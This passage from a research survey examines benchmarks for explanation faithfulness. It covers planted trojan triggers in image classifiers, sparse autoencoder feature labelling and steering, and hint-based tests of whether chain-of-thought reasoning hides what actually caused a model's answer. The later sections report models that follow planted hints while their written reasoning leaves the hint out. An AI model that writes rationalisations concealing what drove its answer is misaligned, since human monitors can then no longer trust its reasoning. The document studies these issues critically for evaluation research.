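The prototype classifier ProtoPNet did especially badly on correctness, scoring 0.24, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52. Its explanations seemed to rank the parts roughly in reverse order. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, first blamed the way the benchmark displayed ProtoPNet's matches, as filled rectangles instead of detailed similarity maps. They later found an error in the published code. Fixing it raised the score to 0.75, and switching to similarity maps raised it to 0.83, a rank correlation of 0.66. The switch also lowered the preservation score from 0.91 to 0.84, because the rectangles had marked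 too many parts, which the test doesn't penalise.

Knowing the ground truth therefore didn't prevent a serious mistake in the evaluation. A score far below chance might have been a warning, but Hesse and colleagues thought it was consistent with earlier criticism of ProtoPNet.

They also checked whether ProtoPNet matched patches to prototypes showing the same bird part. Of 1,000 patches in test images, only 510 touched the same part as the matching prototype. In another check, 26.3% of the patches touched no part, while 18.5% covered four or five. A patch that covers nearly the whole bird will almost always share a part with its prototype, so even 510 may be too high. However, Opłatek and colleagues show an example in which the rectangle covers almost the entire bird but the similarity map is much more precise.

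Hesse and colleagues describe this check as a test of coherence, meaning how reasonable an explanation seems to a person. If the network treats a beak and a foot as similar, a faithful explanation will show that match and fail the check. Exact part labels make the check easy to automate, but it still measures plausibility.

### Pasted objects, altered photographs and planted triggers

Other researchers add known features to real photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of objects into ten kinds of scenes and trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the second's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution map should therefore assign the object more importance for the first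 network than for the second.

This standard is relative, so nobody needs to know exactly how important the object is. Yang and Kim could also vary the importance in steps. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, one of the ten kinds of scenes, removing them lowered accuracy on those scenes from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's maps followed this change fairly closely, while guided backpropagation's hardly changed.

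In another test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods still highlighted the dog in more than 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. But the gradient did poorly at distinguishing the object network from the scene network, so a method's rank depended on which error the test measured.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made sure that the network had to use the added feature. They took photographs of two bird species and randomly reassigned the labels, so that the birds no longer predicted them. They then altered every image with one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. In general, if each label stays the same with probability r and otherwise flips:

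highest expected accuracy without the added feature = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a network that ignores the watermark will be right only half the time on average. Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70% had a test accuracy above 95%, so these networks must have relied almost entirely on the watermark. Nearly all of the saliency should then fall in the altered region. SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69% there. A uniform map would have put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image.

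Zhou and colleagues also treated a watermark's absence as evidence. If only positive images have a watermark, its absence is a good reason to answer "negative". They therefore counted the place where the watermark could have appeared as correct for both labels. Saliency methods usually detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they might mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

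Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers called trojans in an image classifier. For example, they added a smiley emoji to a small share of the training images and labelled these images "bullfrog". After training, the network classified 95.8% of new images with the emoji as "bullfrog". They used 16 methods to compute maps for 100 images with planted patches, and correlated each map with the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. Five other methods beat it modestly on average.

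The high success rate shows that the emoji caused the answer, but the network may have used only part of it, so a faithful map might match only part of the patch.

### When the model learns another rule

Designing the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended rule. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on images of dogs and birds in which the background always predicted the label, and argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same data could reach high accuracy by using the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct and still failed the test.

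In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge of synthetic images. A network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who assumed that the network used every relevant object would have marked down a faithful map for leaving out the centre.

The verification step in SMERF would detect a network that ignored an entire object, because Kim and colleagues tested combinations with and without each object. But it can't show which pixels of a box mattered. If a network recognised boxes by their corners, a faithful map would have a high share of its saliency inside the box but could have low overlap with the whole box.

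Some recent work still assumes that the network learned the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places coloured shapes on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and uses the outline of each shape as the correct map. It says one can "reasonably assume" that the outlines match the regions the model uses. Using different backgrounds for training and testing makes the model less likely to rely on the background, but the model could still recognise a triangle by one corner.

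A stricter solution is to set the network's internal values by hand. In *AttributionLab*, the network counts the pixels of several chosen colours and names the most common one. Write r, g and b for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and I for a function that is 1 if a value matches the chosen colour and 0 otherwise. Then:

colour detected = max(0, I(r) + I(g) + I(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only when all three values match. Every pixel of a chosen colour counts equally, so the correct map is known exactly. On this network, DeepSHAP found the right pixels but gave some positive credit and others negative credit, even when they were neighbours of a similar colour. *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs synthetic data with handmade models, because trained models may reach the same accuracy in different ways. The disadvantage is that handmade networks may differ in important ways from the trained ones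 people want to explain.

### Features that stand out anyway

Even when a network uses a planted feature, a method may highlight it for the wrong reason. Watermarks and emojis have sharp edges, and many saliency methods respond strongly to edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. Watermarks appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on no training images in the third.

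The networks from the first condition clearly used the watermark. Their classification score (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.92 when the watermark still indicated the class and 0.79 when it didn't. If saliency methods showed what a network had learned, they should have given the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others. But for all five methods, the training condition explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45%.

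A benchmark with only the first kind of network would have credited these methods with finding the watermark. Clark and colleagues point to a well-known case in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on images of horses. The map might have looked similar for a classifier that had learned no shortcut, although people took it as proof that the method had exposed a shortcut in the original classifier.

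Some of the other maps may still have been right. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on images without them and 0.87 when half of the images had one, so the watermark must have affected their output even though they hadn't learned to associate it with dogs. A map that highlights the watermark could be faithfully showing that effect. But the maps were too similar to show which networks had learned the shortcut, which is what a developer would want to know.

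A test that uses only networks that rely on the planted feature can't distinguish a faithful method from one that highlights anything conspicuous. The test should therefore include a control network, for which the feature is present but doesn't predict the label, as in Yang and Kim's comparison between object and scene networks.

### From synthetic images to real models

*AttributionLab* states precisely what a synthetic test can establish. If a method is supposed to work for a whole class of networks, its faithfulness must reach some threshold γ on every network in the class. A score below γ on one network therefore disproves the general claim, but a passing score on one network leaves the others untested. In SMERF, for example, several methods passed on average when one region mattered but failed under the rules with interacting regions.

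A developer usually cares about one particular model, and a method that fails on other models may still work on that one. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues similarly expect methods that fail on their synthetic images to be less effective on real tasks. This is reasonable if the synthetic task is easier in every relevant way, but some synthetic tasks are harder in certain ways. For example, it is harder for Grad-CAM to locate a 4-pixel box than a car that fills half a photograph.

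The rankings don't even agree across synthetic and semi-synthetic tests:

| Test | Did relatively well | Did relatively badly |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and boxes, one region | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | Gradient, guided backpropagation |
| FunnyBirds, methods usable on several networks | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM and RISE, on completeness |
| Pasted dog with no effect on the output | Grad-CAM, gradient | Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation |
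| Planted patches | Occlusion | Most gradient-based methods |

Integrated Gradients ranks near the top in two of these tests and does badly in the other two. The results don't conflict, because the networks and scoring rules differ, but they give little reason to expect any one ranking to hold for natural photographs. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested methods in a more uniform setting, using data with known logical relations, and also found that many methods changed rank from one scenario to another.

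Direct evidence about natural images is scarce because it requires a trusted measure of faithfulness on those images too. *ConEx* (2026), for example, evaluates a new saliency method on FunnyBirds and on outlines of objects in natural images. Good results on both would show that a method has two desirable properties, but not that its faithfulness carries over to natural images, because the outlines measure only localisation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses FunnyBirds as one of several benchmarks.

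Hesse and colleagues thought that their findings translated well to real data, because many of them agreed with earlier studies. But one of those findings, ProtoPNet's poor correctness, turned out to come mostly from the coding error. Their recommendation to use FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images seems safer. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) brings the two kinds of test closer together by removing labelled parts from real photographs and filling the holes with generated content. The filled images differ less from the originals than images with blank patches do, although the removal is still less clean than on a synthetic bird.

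Zhou and colleagues suggest another way to narrow the gap. Before explaining a real model, developers can train similar models that must use a known feature and check whether the planned method finds it. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, and developers worry that a classifier uses the stamp to recognise cancer cases. They could randomise the labels of ordinary X-rays, add a similar stamp to those labelled positive and train the same kind of network. They should also train a control network on X-rays where the stamp is equally common in both classes. If the maps highlight the stamp equally strongly for both networks, developers can't use them to tell whether the real classifier relies on it.

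## Machine-written labels for features inside language models

Researchers who study language models often want to explain one part of the network instead of one prediction. The explanation is usually a short label, such as "mentions of baseball". A large model has too many parts for people to label by hand, so another language model writes the labels and often judges them too. The label and the judge's score are both easily obtained proxies, the label for what the part does and the score for a careful check of the label.

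### Sparse autoencoder features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in that list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

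A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

x ≈ b + sum over features f of z(f) × d(f)

Here d(f) is the direction of feature f, and b is a constant. Training keeps the reconstruction error small while limiting how many features are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept in the model. Training doesn't use any concept names, so the features still need labels.

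### How a model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model:

1. Find texts that strongly activate the neuron.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens with their activations, and ask it for a short explanation.
3. Give a model only the explanation and some text, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
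4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

Other researchers later applied similar procedures to autoencoder features. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the model that writes the labels, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A high score in step 4 doesn't guarantee a good label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident GPT-4 labels had high error rates and that the labelled neurons had little or no causal effect. The choice of texts for scoring was part of the problem.

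### Removing and adding concept labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe most scoring methods as a comparison of two lists. One gives the neuron's activation on each text or image, and the other records whether the concept named in the label is present. They tested 18 metrics for comparing the lists by deliberately damaging the second one:

- The missing-labels test erases each "present" with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
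- The extra-labels test marks random additional inputs as "present" until the number has doubled. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

A useful metric should give the damaged list a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

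Rare concepts caused most of the failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts (1%) mention baseball, and a feature is active on exactly those 100. The label "baseball" gets a perfect score on every metric. A label that is too broad covers those 100 texts and 100 unrelated ones, and a label that is too narrow covers only 50 of the baseball texts.

| Metric | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all texts where label and feature agree) | 0.990 | 0.995 |
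| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracy on active and inactive texts) | 0.995 | 0.750 |
| Recall (share of active texts that the label covers) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Precision (share of covered texts that are active) | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Intersection over union | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because the feature is inactive and the label doesn't apply in at least 98% of the texts. For a concept present in a share γ of texts, the broad label loses:

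accuracy: γ

balanced accuracy: γ / (2(1 − γ))

F1: 1/3, whatever the value of γ

All three losses are large at 50%, but the first two almost disappear at 0.01%. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because training encourages their features to be active rarely.

The full results were:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, area under the precision-recall curve |
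| Failed when labels were missing | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed when labels were added | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random texts |
| Failed both | Accuracy, rank correlation (on all texts or on top-and-random texts) |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse area under the precision-recall curve |

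"Inverse" metrics swap the roles of the neuron and the concept. In a common kind of human evaluation, people judge whether a label fits the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. This amounts to measuring recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

Bills and colleagues used correlation, which passed, but computed it on "top-and-random" texts, where half the sample activates the neuron strongly and the other half is random. In the baseball example, with 25 texts of each kind, each random text has a 1% chance of being one that the broad label wrongly covers. There is therefore a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that the sample contains no such text and the broad label gets a perfect score. In the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, the score fell in only 22.6% of cases at this frequency. They suggest that evaluators could keep oversampling strongly activating texts if they correct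 for it statistically.

They also compared the metrics on neurons with known functions, mainly in the last layer of classifiers, where each neuron represents one class. Correlation scored 0.88 on all inputs but 0.66 on top-and-random samples, where a score of 1 means that every correct label ranked above every wrong one. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but adding a constant to every activation almost destroyed its performance on one set of neurons.

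Passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient. The tests used trusted concept labels, so they check the metric but not the judge that decides whether a concept is present. Besides the risk that top-and-random sampling hides a bad label, even a small error rate in the judge can make a good label for a rare concept look bad. Suppose the judge finds all 100 baseball texts but also wrongly reports baseball in 1% of the other 9,900. The correct label's F1 then falls to 0.67, the same as for the broad label.

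### AxBench

All these scores measure how well a label describes the texts that activate a feature. A label may also lead readers to expect the feature to have certain effects. If a feature represents baseball, strengthening it, which researchers call steering, should make the model write about baseball.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both expectations on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It drew its concepts from machine-written labels for features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for these models, sampling 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions with responses that included the concept. Gemma's unmodified responses served as negative examples. The test set also had harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. The machine-written label therefore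 determined what counted as a positive example, so if the label was wrong, the benchmark tested the feature on a concept it didn't represent.

To steer the model, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to its activation vectors. A language model gave each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant response without the concept scores 0. They chose the multiple on five instructions and tested it on five others.

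The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's own supervised method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
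| Linear probe (a simple trained classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the given label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

When Wu and colleagues ignored the given label and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders often contained a feature that could detect the concept, and much of the original failure came from pairing the concept with the wrong feature.

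The size of this improvement is less certain. Simple word counts also reached 0.914, so the generated texts contained easy clues to their labels. One model wrote the positive training examples and another wrote the negatives, so the selection may have partly favoured features that respond to writing style. The harder negatives in the test set limit this advantage but may not remove it.

Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was also excellent at detection but poor at steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders did poorly partly because the automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But a label that accurately describes what activates a feature evidently isn't enough to predict how the feature will steer.

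### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these are two different roles. Input features detect patterns in the text, while output features change what the model writes next. To find out which tokens a feature promotes, they multiply its direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. They keep the top 20 tokens and calculate:

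input score = share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20

For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature strengthened − P without it

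One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored highly on both. A label based on the texts that activate the "primary" feature can therefore be correct but useless for steering.

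Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench and left out features with low output scores. The table shows steering scores for the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| The same, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
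| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it came from choosing features. Before any filtering, the rerun already showed three quarters of the increase at layer 31 (0.247 of 0.330) and 29% at layer 20. The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different sample of instructions, while the scores for the rival methods came from the original paper. They also report that autoencoders reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure is relative to LoRA, and it falls to 87% relative to ReFT-r1.

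Filtering also removes concepts from the test. If the feature labelled "baseball" has a low output score, the filter drops baseball instead of substituting a better baseball feature. The averages for the other methods still include every concept, and nobody has checked whether those methods would also do better on the concepts that remain. The effect at layer 20 is large enough to suggest that the output score identifies features that can steer, but it doesn't show that autoencoders can steer towards any chosen concept nearly as well as LoRA.

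### Did the labels manufacture the failure?

A feature can get a low steering score because it has little effect, it steers towards something other than its label, or the judge fails to recognize successful steering. Only the first is a failure of the feature. Filtering by output score leaves the labels unchanged, so it mainly addresses the first cause.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern, scoring matches with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare. After excluding rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

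With these human labels, steering on several forums did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Prompting also improved, probably because the tags were simpler than the machine-written labels, so part of steering's gain may come from easier concepts. But when outputs were rated only on whether the concept was present, steering nearly matched prompting with the human labels, while the gap was much larger with the machine-written ones. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

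This is the best evidence that poor labels caused part of the failure, but it doesn't show how large a part, because Jørgensen and Hansen changed the features as well as the labels. Their chosen features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with the original machine-written labels. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature using 20 instructions, whereas AxBench used five.

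Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge also made mistakes, giving a concept score of 0 to several responses that matched the label. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

Even with human labels, features still need to be chosen by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer a model towards it.

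### Planted features

None of these experiments shows whether an autoencoder has found the concepts that the model actually uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial activation vectors from known directions. They train the autoencoder on these vectors alone, then compare the directions it learns with the known ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as directions in vectors of 100 numbers, with an average of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, which would normally look like a reasonably good reconstruction. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all common ones. The fourth,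 TopK, recovered 43%.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 planted features in vectors of 768 numbers. Many of the features form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. To measure recovery, they paired each learned direction with a different planted one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoders that recovered the features best were relatively poor at reconstruction. Another type reconstructed the vectors well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the planted features. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it was a poor guide to recovery in both studies.

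The artificial vectors are sums of fixed directions, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. Real language models may not work this way, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark only as a minimum requirement.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same planted features to check metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection of autoencoder tests. He trained 35 autoencoders, added a perfect one and some deliberately damaged ones, and recreated three of the metrics:

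- Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important to one classifier and checks that similar classifiers still work.
- Spurious correlation removal trains a biased classifier, for example on data where all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to gender are removed.

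The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and recovery of the planted features. The columns show how this correlation changes with the number of autoencoder features the metric uses or removes.

| Metric | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

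Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well but did not separate good autoencoders clearly. With 16 features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation correlated better with recovery when Chanin tested it on planted features that the autoencoders were too small to be expected to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than recovery. With 10 features, spurious correlation removal looks acceptable, but it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either of the last two metrics.

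Automated labelling can't be tested in this way, because the planted features have no meaning in words. Chanin could measure only its reliability. On one real autoencoder, the labelling score averaged 0.839 across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

Korznikov and colleagues provide evidence on whether a high score means that the features are real. They trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were also close on sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72).

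The comparison is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because the partly random autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In one version, which matched the trained autoencoders on labelling, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the start. In the other versions, part of the autoencoder trained freely. A partly random feature may also be active on a recognisable group of texts, in which case its label is accurate and deserves a high score. But the score then shows only that the label describes when the feature is active, not that the language model uses the feature.

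## Constructed examples of unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and readers often take these steps as an account of how it reached the answer. Given a chemistry question, for example, a model might write a calculation that ends in option B. The text could be the same whether the calculation produced the answer or the model settled on B for another reason and then wrote a calculation to fit.

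Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models and asked human annotators to identify the unfaithful ones. Two annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97. But agreement after discussion shows only that the labels are reliable, not that they are correct. A model may skip a step on paper and still carry it out internally, and a complete argument may have had no effect on the answer.

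Expert annotation is also slow, so researchers often construct unfaithful examples instead.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a cheap construction in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning, even when the features changed the answer. A typical test now works as follows:

1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
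2. Add a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint and as unfaithful if it doesn't.

The switch gives the researcher evidence of one real cause of the answer. Step 4 is more debatable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a cause may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then measured whether this reasoning had affected the answer anyway. Write p(question, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a piece of reasoning. Then:

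direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, new reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

The model wrote the new reasoning after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor therefore still carried some of the hint's influence.

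This is good evidence that the reasoning contributed to the decision rather than being added afterward. But a reader would still not learn that the professor's opinion had shaped the argument, which a developer looking for hidden influences needs to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts whenever mentions happen at random. If each attempt has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of at least one mention. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the answer. This result is more informative because it suggests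 that some hints almost never appear in the reasoning.

### The choice of judge

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge matched their manual labels on 80% of examples, but only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the examples mentioned the hint, so always outputting "no mention" would have matched about 84% of the labels. Their main findings held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

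*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer. A search for 38 word patterns rated the reasoning as faithful in 74.4% of cases. This rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models judged the cases that the patterns missed. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, gave 69.7%. The table shows the percentages from the last two classifiers by type of hint.

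| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Question metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Unethical information | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| Information about the grader | 80.6 | 77.7 |

The largest gap comes from reasoning that mentions a professor's suggestion of B and then presents an independent analysis that also arrives at B. The word patterns label this faithful because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet labels it unfaithful because the text doesn't give the professor's view as a reason for the answer.

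Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems closer to faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim that it agreed with the hint independently is probably false. A mention may be enough for a human monitor who only needs to know that the hint was there.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the patterns and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% with the patterns and panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025. That study used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the choice of judge explains only part of the difference.

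Young had no human labels, so the study couldn't show which classifier was right. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the data, used agreement between the classifiers as its validity check because labelling thousands of cases by hand would have cost too much. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the panel read at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, while Sonnet read up to 8,000. Young's figures for the word patterns alone are also inconsistent. The breakdown by model matches the overall 74.4%, but the breakdown by hint implies about 82%.

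Human raters wouldn't necessarily be able to tell whether reasoning is faithful. *SpatialChain* (2026) compared a judge with six annotators on reasoning about images. The judge's scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.27 for faithfulness and 0.14 for correctness. The judge often penalised reasoning that reached the right answer without using the object relations recorded in the dataset, while people who saw only the image found the same reasoning acceptable.

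Judges agree better on narrower questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses "faithful" to mean only that the reasoning matches the final answer, and comparisons between judges gave kappas of 0.75 and 0.65, though on just 16 outputs. Checking for a match can't reveal a hidden hint, because reasoning that rationalises a hinted answer also matches it.

### Training detectors on constructed examples

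Planted hints can also supply examples for training a detector of unfaithful reasoning. A simpler method is to give a model the answer and instruct it to write a justification. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether detectors trained on either kind of example recognise the reasoning that human annotators marked as unfaithful in FaithCoT-Bench.

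| Set | Faithful examples | Unfaithful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, seven models | The model solves a maths problem correctly | The model receives the correct answer and writes a convincing derivation |
| Hint-induced, two models | The model solves a problem correctly without a hint | The model fails without a hint, then switches to the correct answer after a hint and doesn't mention it |
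| Human-annotated, four models | Annotators judged the reasoning faithful | Annotators judged the reasoning unfaithful |

The main hint was a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer. On maths problems, it produced 185 unfaithful examples from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B, with 428 and 464 faithful ones for comparison.

The detectors were linear classifiers that read the model's activations at the end of the text. Angdembay and colleagues first removed the instruction or hint and passed the question and reasoning through the model again, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by detecting the hint. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

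They split the human-annotated set by whether the answer was correct, because 233 of its 340 unfaithful examples (69%) had wrong answers, up from about 52% in an earlier version of the dataset. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic metrics they tested. A detector could therefore score well on the whole set just by recognising wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, did better overall (0.782), but its AUC was 0.830 on correct answers and only 0.679 on wrong ones. No automatic metric was detectably better than chance on the wrong answers.

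Detectors beat chance in all seven models within the instructed set. The surface baseline uses only features of the writing style, not activations.

| Model | Detector | Surface baseline |
|---|---|---|
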